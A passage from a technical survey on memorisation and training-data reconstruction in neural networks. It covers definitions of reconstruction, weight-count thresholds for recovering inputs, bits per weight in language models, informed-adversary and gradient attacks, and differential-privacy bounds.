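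Extraction is the only one of these methods that works on data the owner did not prepare in advance, and the only one that demonstrates input memorisation directly. The difficulty is much less serious for small classifiers in a laboratory, because researchers know the whole training set and can retrain without any example they choose.

### Attempts at a definition

Cohen and colleagues tried to define reconstruction in general, but each definition either included cases that are plainly not reconstruction or excluded cases that plainly are. They don't know whether a single precise definition exists. Instead, they look for one condition that guarantees protection against reconstruction and another that identifies a convincing attack.

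The set-up has a training set $S$, a model trained on it, and an attacker who sees the model and outputs a candidate $z$. A separate rule decides whether $z$ matches $S$. For photographs, the rule might be that $z$ is close to at least one photograph in $S$. Comparing the attacker's success with the best guess anyone could make without the model can miss real reconstruction. Suppose half of all photographs in the source are the Mona Lisa and the other half are portraits of random citizens. Practically every training set contains the Mona Lisa, so guessing it succeeds almost every time. No attacker can beat that baseline by much, so under this comparison an attacker who recovers a citizen's portrait appears to have achieved nothing.

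One repair is to count a candidate only if its probability of matching a new dataset from the same source is below some threshold. But no single threshold suits every case. If the data are random bits and the attacker's task is to name one bit correctly, any answer matches a new dataset half the time. With a threshold below one half, no answer counts, so every training method is classed as safe, even one that publishes its data. With a higher threshold, blind guessing succeeds half the time, so no method is classed as safe unless the definition tolerates a 50% success rate.

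Their solution uses the attacker as its own baseline. They call it Narcissus resiliency, after the youth in Greek myth who was obsessed with his own reflection. In terms of photographs, the test goes like this. Draw two sets, $S$ and $T$, from the same source. Train on $S$ only, let the attacker output a candidate, and check the same candidate against both sets. Over many repetitions, the training method is protected if, for every attacker,

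$$\Pr[z \text{ matches } S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[z \text{ matches } T] + \delta.$$

An attacker who outputs the Mona Lisa or a generic green blob matches $S$ and $T$ equally often and gains nothing. An attacker who outputs a citizen's portrait matches $S$ and almost never $T$, which breaks the inequality. With random bits, the attacker has to get $k$ of them right with probability noticeably above $2^{-k}$.

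Whether the hash table reveals its inputs depends on what the attacker knows about their source. If every possible image is equally likely, the attacker cannot choose among the $2^{24{,}556}$ images that share a hash, so the candidate matches neither set. If the source is the known list of 60,000 photographs, the attacker can output one that the table flags, which matches $S$ about 94% of the time and $T$ about 0.2% of the time. The table holds the same 2,100 bits in both cases, so a claim that a model reveals its inputs is incomplete unless it states what the attacker knows about the source.

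Cohen and colleagues prove that differential privacy gives this kind of protection under every possible matching rule, when $S$ and $T$ are drawn from any two datasets that differ in one example. Narcissus resiliency in general is weaker, and it doesn't always hold across repeated releases. For example, one release might be a random string, and another the secret combined with that string. Each alone reveals nothing about the secret, but together they reveal it.

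### Judging one finished model

The Narcissus criterion concerns a training method, and testing it takes many training runs. Often there is only one model and one training set. For that case, Cohen and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.

Their starting point is the program that contains the answer. One might require the attack program to be shorter than the string it recovers, so that it has no room for a copy. That isn't enough, because a very short program can print "34" a thousand times without any model. The attack should instead be much shorter than the shortest program that produces an acceptable copy with no access to the model. They measure its quality as

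$$1 - \frac{\text{length of the attack program}}{\text{length of the shortest program that works without the model}},$$

where a value close to 1 means that nearly all of the information came from the model.

Suppose, for example, that the attack is a 20-kilobyte program and that an acceptable copy of one CIFAR-10 photograph takes at least 1.5 kilobytes to describe. If the attack recovers only one photograph, it fails, because a program containing the photograph would be shorter. If it recovers 45, describing them without the model takes 67.5 kilobytes, and the attack's quality is about 0.7.

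This test is also stricter about the hash table than the Narcissus criterion is. To recover the 100 photographs, the attack program has to include the list of 60,000, which is 184 megabytes of pixels, while the 100 photographs take about 0.3 megabytes, so the quality is far below zero. Because the list counts toward the size of the attack program, a table that only points to entries in a list does not count as storing the pixels.

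However, nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A tester can instead run several compressors on the recovered data and check that every result is much longer than the attack. This check can fail because some strings look random to every compressor but still come from a very short program.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, assuming standard cryptography works, no efficient test can reliably tell whether a short program could produce a string without the model. Suppose a model stores all but the last 10,000 bits of a 100-million-bit string, and the attack program contains those 10,000 bits. If the string is truly random, the attack has extracted almost all of it from the model. But if a generator expanded a 100-bit secret into the string, a short program containing the secret could print it without the model. No efficient test can distinguish the two cases.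 Photographs aren't designed to hide a short secret in this way, so compression is probably a reasonable guide for them, but it can't prove that the model stored them.

### Ten attacks under one set of rules

Wen and colleagues needed measures that work for very different attacks. They report the average distance from a recovered image to its nearest training image, and coverage, which is the share of training images that are the nearest match for at least one recovered image. An attack that outputs one training photograph a thousand times scores well on distance but poorly on coverage.

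None of the ten attacks recovered its training set exactly. On face-recognition networks, coverage was lower for larger training sets. For one of the strongest attacks, it fell from 100% with 1,000 training images to about 14% with 20,000. The 100% is weak evidence of recovery, because even attacks with very poor output reached it. Wen and colleagues looked for the nearest match only within the same class, and with 1,000 images each class probably had about one, so there was little else for an output to match.

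They also compared recovery with label memorisation, whose average score fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. They showed GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, a real photograph and versions of it recovered from networks trained on six different amounts of data, and asked which version was most similar to the photograph. For one attack, it chose the version from the smallest training set 34% of the time and the version from the largest 5% of the time. Random choice would give 17% for each.

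In this experiment, networks that memorise more labels also seem to yield better reconstructions of their training images. But the size of the training set affects both label memorisation and reconstruction quality, so the experiment can't show that one causes the other. Wen and colleagues also selected the recovered images by their similarity to the real photographs, which their definition forbids an attacker to do. That is acceptable for comparing networks, but it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve.

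In another experiment, closer to a canary test, they added a black square to the corner of some training images and checked whether it appeared in the recovered images. Two of the attacks reproduced the square clearly, so their output contained some information from the model. But many training images shared the square, and a shared pattern is much easier to recover than the details of one photograph.

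### From a membership test to the inputs

Wen and colleagues note that an attacker could in principle recover a training set with a membership test that never makes a mistake and a list that includes every training example. They consider both assumptions too strong and know of nobody who has tried it. In November 2026, Levi and Dagan worked out how good the test and the list have to be.

Their basic attack runs a membership test on every entry in a list of candidates. For $n$ training examples and an error tolerance $\delta$, the list has $n^2/\delta$ entries, so that $n$ random draws from it are unlikely to include the same candidate twice. Each entry could produce a false positive, so the false-positive rate must be below about $\delta^2/n^2$, which is $\delta$ divided by the length of the list. If the test detects a share $q$ of the members, the attacker recovers about $qn$ training examples.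 The argument works for any training method and any membership test that meets these conditions.

These conditions are hard to meet. The CIFAR-10 test by Carlini and colleagues used 25,000 training images and had a detection rate of 2.2% at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the list would have 625 billion entries, and the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 600 trillion. No experiment could check a rate that low directly, and a real source of photographs doesn't come with such a list.

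The basic version also requires the model to store very little. With 100 training examples and a million candidates, the hash table would meet the condition with 34-bit hashes. A table of 3,500 bits would then be enough to recover all 100 photographs, because the candidate list already contains them. This counts as reconstruction in Levi and Dagan's sense, but it is poor evidence of input memorisation, since the model only has to identify the right entries.

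Their faster version, for convex problems, extracts more from the model itself, because the attacker reads one candidate per category from the weights. Within a category, a small share of the positions have fixed values, and the rest fall into blocks whose values all have the same sign. The attacker knows the fixed values and the blocks, but not which sign each block has in the training example. To find a block's sign, the attacker adds up the model's weights over the block, counting some positions more than others, and checks whether the total is positive or negative. Training has shifted the weights slightly towards each training example, and in a large enough block this shift outweighs the noise from the other examples.

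For 100 training examples, the theorem requires $10^{16}$ values per input. An input of that size has 10,000 blocks of around a trillion values each, and a category contains nearly $2^{10{,}000}$ possible inputs. The attacker gets the 10,000 signs of a training example from the weights, and everything else about it from the arrangement of the category. So the model does store something about each recovered input that the attacker was not given, but it is a tiny part of the input, and Levi and Dagan designed the inputs to be easy to decode.

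## How many weights it takes to hold labels and to hold inputs

Fitting $n$ labels means satisfying $n$ equations, one for each label. These equations usually have a solution when there are at least $n$ adjustable weights, so about 100 weights should be enough to fit the labels of 100 photographs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, call this the classical condition and find it puzzling that practitioners use so many more weights than it requires.

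Recovering the inputs means solving for the pixel values, given the weights. The 100 frog and truck photographs have $dn = 3{,}072 \times 100 = 307{,}200$ pixel values, and each weight supplies one equation, so recovery should take about 307,200 weights. This count is only a guide, because some equations may repeat others and a system can have several solutions.

Fitting labels can also take the larger number of weights. Bubeck and Sellke prove, for a broad class of data and models, that a model needs $d$ times more weights to fit the labels smoothly than just to fit them. In a smooth fit, a small change to the input changes the output only a little.

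### Fewer weights, longer numbers

A network can fit $n$ labels with far fewer than $n$ weights. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) constructs a network with about $\sqrt n$ weights that labels any $n$ inputs correctly, as long as no two inputs are too close together. The network projects each input onto a line, which turns a photograph into a single position, and rounds it. It divides the line into about $\sqrt n$ stretches with about $\sqrt n$ training inputs in each. For each stretch it stores two very long whole numbers, one made of the inputs' rounded positions written end to end and the other of their labels in the same order. The later layers read the first number a few digits at a time until they find the input's position, then output the matching digits of the second.

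The network is a hash table that packs its rows into a few very large weights. With 100 photographs, each rounded position takes about 25 bits if the distance between any two photographs, treated as lists of numbers, is at least half the length of the longest one. The network stores every label but doesn't have the capacity to store the photographs.

The construction reduces the number of weights but not the total number of bits, because each weight has to be about $\sqrt n$ bits long. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 50,000 two-class labels would take 224 weights of 224 bits each, or about 50,000 bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with so few weights needs long ones. If every weight has a fixed length, such as 32 bits, the number of weights must grow almost in proportion to $n$.

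They leave open whether ordinary training can find such a network. Even if it can, the network might not be useful. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, prove that for almost any data distribution, some network with about $\sqrt n$ weights fits all $n$ training examples but does badly on new ones. For networks that people actually train, about $n$ weights is the more useful estimate.

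### A network with a frozen first layer

Iurada and colleagues tested the $dn$ count on the random features model, a two-layer network that trains only its second layer. The first layer is a table $V$ of random numbers with $p$ rows and $d$ columns, which never changes. Each row gives one weighted sum of the pixel values, and an activation function $\sigma$, a simple curve, turns each sum into a number called a feature. The model multiplies the $p$ features by $p$ trained weights $\theta$ and adds up the results:

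$$f(x) = \varphi(x)^\top \theta, \qquad \varphi(x) = \sigma(Vx).$$

Since $V$ is random, it contains no information about the training set. Everything the model stores about its data is in the $p$ numbers of $\theta$.

Training starts from $\theta = 0$ and minimises the squared error. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training photograph's feature vector to $\theta$, so the finished weights are a weighted sum of those vectors:

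$$\theta^* = c_1\varphi(x_1) + c_2\varphi(x_2) + \dots + c_n\varphi(x_n).$$

An attacker who knows $V$, $\sigma$ and $\theta^*$ has $p$ equations here. For the 100 photographs, the unknowns are the 307,200 pixel values and the 100 coefficients.

### Why the features identify the photographs

The features of a set of candidate images span the training features if the feature vector of every training photograph is a weighted sum of the candidates' feature vectors. Iurada and colleagues prove that every candidate in such a set must lie close to some training photograph when $p$ grows faster than $dn\log^2 d$ and $n$ is at most proportional to $d$. All inputs have length $\sqrt d$, and "close" means at a distance that is small compared with $\sqrt d$.

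The proof can be illustrated by adding two unrelated training photographs and rescaling the sum to the common length. The cosine of the angle between this blend and each photograph is about 0.71. The squares of the two cosines add up to 1, so the two photographs account for the blend completely. With a linear activation, such as $\sigma(z) = z$, the blend's features are the same blend of the two photographs' features.

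Under the theorem's assumptions, the curved part of the activation depends instead on the third and higher powers of the cosine. If a blend has a cosine of 0.71 with each of two training photographs, the cube of each cosine is about 0.35, and the squares of those cubes add up to only about 0.25. The proof shows that a candidate whose features are a weighted sum of the training features must reach a total of about 1, which is possible only if its cosine with one training photograph is about 1. This rules out blends. The condition on $p$ is needed because these relations have to hold for every possible candidate at once, and it takes many random features to make them accurate enough.

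With a linear activation, the conclusion is false. The features of two photographs span exactly the same space as the features of their sum and difference, however many weights the network has.

A curved activation can still lose the sign of the input. If $\sigma(-z)$ equals $\sigma(z)$ or $-\sigma(z)$ for every $z$, then a photograph and its negative have the same features up to sign, and the weights can't be used to tell them apart. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, partly has this problem because it equals half of $z$ plus half of $|z|$, and the curved part, $|z|$, is the same for $z$ and $-z$. In the experiments with ReLU, some photographs were recovered as negatives. When Iurada and colleagues added tanh, an S-shaped curve whose curved part changes sign with its input, no negatives appeared.

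### Recovering 100 photographs

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the whole space that the training features span, but a real attacker has only $\theta^*$, a single vector in that space. The practical method therefore starts from 100 images of random noise, $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_n$, and measures how much of $\theta^*$ their features leave unexplained:

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{c}\left\| \theta^* - \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\,\varphi(\hat x_j)\right\|^2.$$

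It then adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until this remainder is practically zero.

Iurada and colleagues trained models of many sizes on the 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. The training error vanished near $p = 100$. The reconstruction error, which is the average distance between recovered images and originals after the best one-to-one pairing, stayed high until $p$ was of the order of 307,200 and then fell. With ten times as many trained weights, about 3.07 million, the recovered images were visually indistinguishable from the originals.

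For models well below the threshold, the method found images that accounted for the weights almost perfectly but were not the training images. Many different sets of images can produce the same weights when there are too few equations, so a remainder of zero is not evidence that the method has found the training set.

Above the threshold, the evidence for input memorisation is strong. The method starts from noise and outputs as many images as there were training photographs. It uses the originals only to score these images, not to discard any, although with ReLU the scoring also picks the better sign for each image. With 50 training photographs and 60 candidates, 50 candidates matched the photographs and the other ten were duplicates. With too few candidates, the outputs were often mixtures of several photographs. An attacker who did not know $n$ in advance could therefore add candidates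 until the first duplicate appeared.

The attacker needs the random table $V$, which for the largest of these models has about 9.4 billion entries. The method also worked on 20 larger photographs with 12,288 values each, again at $p = 10dn$. Experiments on random points on a sphere, with several choices of $n$ and $d$, showed the same two thresholds.

### Networks that train every layer

Iurada and colleagues then applied the method to networks in which all layers were trained. They used only the change in the last layer's weights during training, and computed the features with the trained earlier layers. For a two-layer ReLU network trained on ten CIFAR-10 photographs, one from each class, the reconstruction error began to fall when the last layer had more than $dn = 30{,}720$ weights. With 100 photographs and $4dn$ last-layer weights, the recovered images again looked the same as the originals.

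That network is very large for its data. Its last layer has about 1.2 million weights. With ten outputs, this layer needs 122,880 hidden units, so the first layer has about 377 million weights.

Residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, behaved similarly when trained on ten frog and truck photographs, as did vision transformers trained on five photographs. The threshold also held with other training losses and with weight decay. Pruning, which removes some of the trained weights, raised the number of weights needed.

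The method requires the last layer's starting weights, which someone who downloads a finished model would not normally have. The threshold of $dn$ last-layer weights may also be higher than necessary, because the first layer holds information too. Every training step adds scaled copies of the inputs to the first layer's weights, so the total change in those weights lies in the space that the training inputs span. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) find this space from the first layer and search only within it. A hundred photographs span at most 100 directions, so each candidate has at most 100 unknown coordinates instead of 3,072. On artificial data with 60 values per input, where the inputs lay in a 30-dimensional space, this search recovered the inputs with about half the network width that the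 full search needed.

### Gaps in the proof

The theorem by Iurada and colleagues guarantees that every candidate is close to some training input, but all 100 candidates might be close to the same one. Iurada and colleagues rule this out only for $n = 2$. With three inputs, either two or all three candidates could be close to the same input. Each case needs its own argument, and the number of cases grows quickly with $n$. They also have not proved that every set of images with zero remainder is the training set, or that gradient descent will find such a set.

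Tansley and colleagues close part of this gap. They consider candidates that minimise the remainder exactly, and prove that with enough features every training input has a candidate closer to it than the smallest distance between any two training inputs. The proof requires a bounded activation, which excludes ReLU, and coefficients $c_i$ that are not too close to zero. It also requires many more weights than the experiments use. The number grows at least as fast as $dn^4$, which for 100 photographs is a hundred million times $d$, ignoring constant factors.

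The $dn$ threshold applies to recovering the whole training set. Iurada and colleagues suspect that this is impossible when $p$ is much smaller than $dn$, because at fixed precision it would mean extracting on the order of $dn$ bits from $p$ weights. They add that such a model may still have memorised some of its examples. Outliers are the most likely to be memorised, and the theorem's assumptions exclude data with many extreme outliers. One attack on ordinarily trained networks recovers part of the training set, but only the examples nearest the decision boundary.

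### Bits per weight in language models

How many bits a trained weight holds in practice is a question that researchers have mostly studied in language models. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. A sequence contains exactly $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. The measure is the same as for the frog and truck labels, so a model that gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$ holds

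$$704 + \log_2 p(x)$$

bits about it. They summed this over the training set and repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets. Small sets fitted completely, and beyond a certain size the total stopped rising. The plateau was about 3.5 bits per weight on average with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights. So ordinary training made little use of the extra precision, whereas the construction by Vardi and colleagues depends on it.

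Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the test and found that the number of bits held per weight depends on training time. When they retrained all 2.2 million weights of a model, it held 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model, held less. Adapters of about the same size also differed by half depending on which layers they modified.

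Other studies count only the information in the answers. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts about invented people and found about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not reduce this figure, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". The model gets the subject and relation and has to name the object, and the count includes only the bits needed to specify the object. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applies a similar count to random labels.

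| Study | What the model has to produce | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Whole random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Whole random sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Whole random sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Facts about invented people | about 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | The last item of each fact | 2.0 to 2.2 |
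| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

The first three rows measure input memorisation, because for a language model the labels are the text itself. In the last two rows, the tester supplies the input and the count covers only the label. The models and training methods also differ, so the table does not show that labels are harder to store than sequences.

The figures also depend on which weights one counts. In the largest experiment by Basareh and colleagues, the model stored about 700,000 bits in roughly 321,000 weights. About 99% of those weights were in a table that holds a list of numbers for each subject and relation. Counting only the other weights would give 152 bits per weight, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table.

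At 3.6 bits per weight, storing the 100 photographs in raw form would take about 683,000 weights, or $2.2\,dn$. This is the same order of magnitude as the threshold in the random features experiments, but the two kinds of model are too different for the agreement to mean much.

The measured capacities are more useful as an upper limit. At that rate, the network with 1,649,402 weights that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images could hold about 5.9 million bits. The training labels take up about 166,000 bits and the raw images about 1.2 billion. The network has room for every label and about 240 uncompressed photographs, or more if it stores them in compressed form. But these capacities come from models trained to store as much as possible. A classifier isn't trained to store pixels, so it may hold far fewer photographs or none.

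## Recovery when the attacker already has extra information

Researchers can test whether a model's weights store a particular photograph by giving an attacker everything except that photograph and seeing whether the attacker can reconstruct it. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) give their attacker the finished model, the training procedure and every training example but one. They accept that such an attacker is unrealistic, but chose it because a defence that stops this attacker will also stop anyone who knows less.

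### Solving for the missing example

For some simple models, the attacker can calculate the missing example exactly. Logistic regression has one weight for each input value and a constant called the intercept, $b$. It adds up the weighted inputs and the intercept, and converts the total into a probability $p$ that the label is 1 rather than 0. The gradient of the loss on one example, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight, has a simple form:

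$$r\,(x, 1), \qquad r = p - y.$$

The entries $r\,x$ belong to the weights, and the last entry, $r$, belongs to the intercept.

Training stops at the weights where the gradients of all the examples and the regulariser, a penalty on large weights, add up to zero. Write $\theta$ for the weights and intercept together and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. The attacker can compute every term except the missing example's, so moving the known terms to the other side gives

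$$r\,(x,1) = -\Big(\sum_{\text{known } i} r_i\,(x_i,1) + \lambda\theta\Big).$$

Suppose each input consists of two values and the right-hand side is $(0.06, -0.09, 0.03)$. The last entry is $r$ times 1, so $r = 0.03$. Dividing the other two entries by 0.03 gives $x = (2, -3)$. The label must be $y = 0$, because $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and $r$ is positive.

The attacker doesn't need to know what the inputs look like, and the method works whether or not the model overfits, but training must reach the optimum. If training stopped early and left an error of 0.003 in the first entry, the attacker would get 2.1 instead of 2.

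Recovery also requires the missing point's residual $r$ to be nonzero. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives the example of fitting a straight line to the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ give the same line, so the line alone doesn't determine the data. Knowing that one of the points was $(0,0)$ doesn't help, because the line passes exactly through the missing point and its residual is zero.

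With two missing examples, the attacker gets only a weighted sum of them. For CIFAR-10 photographs that means 3,073 equations for 6,146 unknowns.

A published total of 100 salaries works in much the same way. Someone who knows any 99 of the salaries can work out the last one, but the total is a single number and doesn't contain all 100. Likewise, an informed attacker could recover any one of the 100 frog and truck photographs from a logistic regression, even though its 3,073 parameters are too few to store all 100 in full detail. Recovering each example in turn is therefore not evidence that the weights store every example.

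### A second network that reads the weights

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues' attacker learns from examples. The attacker takes the known training images, adds one new image, and trains a copy of the network with the same settings and starting weights. After repeating this with thousands of different images, the attacker pairs each trained network with its added image and uses the pairs to train another network, the reconstructor, to output the added image from a network's weights. Finally, the attacker gives the reconstructor the target network's weights.

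The attack was tested on small networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with 1,000 target images for each. The error is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the recovered image and the original. The baseline is whichever image the attacker already held that was closest to the original. This is a demanding baseline, because a real attacker wouldn't know which image was closest.

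| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Known training images | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Weights in the attacked network | about 8,000 | about 55,000 |
| Error of the closest image already held | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Error of the attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| With only the network's output scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| With ReLU activations | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| With unknown starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

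If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 attack is typically off by about 7% of the brightness range, compared with 17% for the baseline. The reconstructor learned what pictures look like from tens of thousands of other images, but its reconstructions were on average closer to the target than any image it could have copied, so the extra accuracy must have come from the weights.

Raising the number of known CIFAR-10 images to 50,000 did not weaken the attack, and the extra images could come from CIFAR-100 instead. On MNIST, the reconstructor still beat the baseline when it used only the last 1,010 weights of a larger network. To match the baseline, it needed about 8,000 trained networks as examples for MNIST and about 10,000 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 reconstructor had 226 million weights, about 4,000 times as many as the network it attacked.

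The attack also worked on networks that had memorised hardly any labels. One CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 39.2% of its training images and 38.8% of test images, so its average memorisation score was close to zero. A standard membership test did barely better than guessing, but the reconstruction error was only 0.0049. When Balle and colleagues trained the same network five times as long, training accuracy rose to 61.0% and test accuracy to 45.1%. The network had memorised more labels, but the attack failed, with an error of 0.0761. In this experiment, label memorisation was a poor predictor of whether an input could be recovered.

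But these were weak classifiers. In the most detailed set of CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack failed on every network with test accuracy above 47%. Balle and colleagues don't know why longer training protects the image, and scaling the attack to larger and better networks remains an open problem.

ReLU activations also made recovery harder, because when a ReLU unit outputs zero, its incoming weights get no update from that example. Shamsabadi, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Mnemonist*, tried 20 sets of starting weights and measured error as the average absolute difference plus the average squared difference. The error was about 0.03 every time with a smooth activation, but ranged from 0.05 to 0.29 with ReLU. They then found which units' weights mattered for recovery and trained the reconstructor on those alone, which lowered the error by 12% to 20% in each of four runs. But the two runs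 that began above 0.15, their rough limit for confidently matching a reconstructed picture to its original, stayed above it.

Without the starting weights, the attack failed completely, even though the attacker knew every other training image. Balle and colleagues tried to make up for this by training five million networks, 500 with different starting weights for each of 10,000 images, but the attack still failed. Even deciding whether the image was in the training set became hard, because the random starting weights affected the network's loss on the image about as much as including it in training did.

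### Knowing where training began

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, give their attacker the starting weights and the final weights but none of the training images. Their method relies on a property of very wide networks. Each weight moves so little during training that the output changes almost in a straight line with the weights. As in the random features model, the total change is then a weighted sum with one term for each training image:

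$$\theta_{\text{end}} - \theta_{\text{start}} = \alpha_1 \nabla f(x_1) + \dots + \alpha_n \nabla f(x_n).$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient of the network's output on image $x$ at the starting weights, and the $\alpha$'s are unknown numbers. The attacker searches for images and $\alpha$'s that make the weighted gradients add up to the observed change. Loo and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide network, only the true training set gives an exact match, provided all inputs have length one. The attacker needs the starting weights to compute the left-hand side.

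Real networks have limited width. Loo and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 20 to 500 images, and reconstruction worked better with wider networks and smaller training sets. With 200 MNIST digits and 1,024 units per layer, they recovered about 80 images well, and quality dropped sharply after that. That network has about 1.85 million weights and the images have 156,800 pixel values, so there were enough equations. The error was larger when training had moved the network further from the linear behaviour that the method assumes.

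Loo and colleagues also produced twice as many candidates as there were training images and used the originals to match candidates to images. An attacker without the originals would have 400 candidates and no direct way to tell which 80 or so were good.

The images that were easiest to recover tended to be outliers, but in Balle and colleagues' experiments they were simple pictures with plain backgrounds. Balle and colleagues suspect that their reconstructor does badly on outliers because it learned from ordinary images. If so, a method that relies on prior knowledge may miss the unusual examples that Feldman's theory predicts networks will memorise.

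Loo and colleagues say that the attack is useless if a network is trained from scratch and its starting weights are kept private. But many developers fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further on their own data, and anyone can download the starting weights. Loo and colleagues recovered images from ResNet-18, a standard image network, after fine-tuning it on a few images per class, such as five per class from CIFAR-10. Balle and colleagues found that their attack did worse when the known starting point was a network that had almost finished training, perhaps because a new image then changes the weights less.

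Tansley and colleagues built on Loo and colleagues' argument in their proof for networks with a frozen first layer. They also attacked networks of two, three and five layers trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images, again with known starting weights. For very wide networks, using only the change in the last layer's weights was faster and recovered better images than using the change in all the weights.

*Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) recovers training images from kernel models using only their predictions, without access to the weights. Very wide networks resemble kernel models, but a kernel model stores its training inputs by design, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, because it makes predictions by comparing each new input with them.

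### Gradients sent during training

In federated training, many parties train one network without pooling their data. A central server sends out the current weights, each party returns a gradient computed on its own examples, and the server uses these gradients to update the weights. The aim is for each party's data, such as a hospital's scans, to stay with that party.

A server can recover a scan from the gradient computed on it. For a single unit with an intercept, the gradient on one example is again $r\,(x,1)$, so the server can divide the gradient by its last entry to get the input $x$, without any other training data.

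Averaging gradients over several examples mixes the inputs together. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) shows how to separate them in a two-layer network when the server chooses the weights at random. The gradient of each second-layer weight is a sum over the examples in the batch, with the inputs measured along a different random direction for each weight. The server can combine thousands of these measurements to estimate a table of products of three input values. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, this table splits into the individual inputs in only one way. The network must be about as wide as the input is long, apart from factors that depend on the batch size and the desired accuracy.

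Wang and colleagues stress that none of this requires training or memorisation. The network's weights are random and contain nothing about the scans, so the attacker recovers each scan entirely from the gradient. Successful gradient attacks are therefore strong evidence that federated training can expose data, but no evidence that a finished model stores it. The finished weights combine thousands of gradients, which the attacker can no longer examine separately.

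### How much noise stops recovery

Differential privacy also limits copying by an informed attacker. Ignoring the small allowance $\delta$, Balle and colleagues bound this attacker's chance of making a close copy by $\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\kappa$ is the chance that the best guess made without the model would be close enough.

The protection depends heavily on $\kappa$. If the attacker knows only that the input is a vector of 3,072 numbers with norm at most 1, and a guess within 0.5 of the input counts as close, then $\kappa$ is $0.5^{3{,}072}$ and the bound still rules out recovery at $\varepsilon = 2{,}000$. If the attacker instead has a list of 60,000 equally likely photographs that includes the right one, $\kappa$ is 1 in 60,000. The bound is then about 0.25% at $\varepsilon = 5$, and it gives practically no protection at $\varepsilon = 11$.

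In Balle and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, differential privacy defeated the reconstructor with almost no loss of accuracy, even at values of $\varepsilon$ much too large to stop an informed membership test. At strong privacy settings, the reconstructor still produced realistic MNIST digits, but they were the wrong ones, so a sharp, plausible image does not show that the attack worked.

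Theory can help because one attack's failure proves little about whether another would succeed. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) derives lower limits on the reconstruction error of any attack on two-layer networks under several defences, and shows that some method achieves matching errors.

For photographs, nobody knows $\kappa$, because nobody can say how well an attacker could guess a picture from general knowledge of what pictures look like. Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) studied the question experimentally in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*. Their attacker controls a federated server and designs the network so that the gradient is the input image. The privacy method limits the gradient's size and adds random noise, so the attacker gets a noisy photograph. The attacker then cleans it up with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by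 removing noise from pictures.

The ratio of the size limit to the noise setting measures protection, with a lower ratio meaning more privacy. At a ratio of about 20, the recovered images began to differ from the originals but kept the same general colours and type of subject. At 5 or below, they were no more like the originals than one random test image is like another. A generator trained on everyday photographs did worse on chest X-rays. Theoretical limits that ignore what the generator has learned underestimated what the attacker could recover.

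The attacker can also estimate which details to trust without having the original image. Schwethelm and colleagues ran the generator several times on the same noisy image and looked for features that stayed the same across runs, since details the generator invents tend to vary. In their example, a face's hair colour stayed consistent down to a ratio of 20, and its apparent gender down to 5.

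## Recovering training images from a classifier's weights

Someone who downloads a trained classifier usually gets only its final weights, not the starting weights, the gradients or the training photographs. Model inversion, an older method, generates images using the classifier's scores and seldom produces a training image. A newer method has recovered real training images by using the weights to set up an equation that those images must satisfy.

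### Searching for a high score

Model inversion starts from an image of random noise and uses gradient descent to change its pixels to raise the network's score for one class. The weights stay fixed, unlike in training, where gradient descent adjusts them to fit the images.

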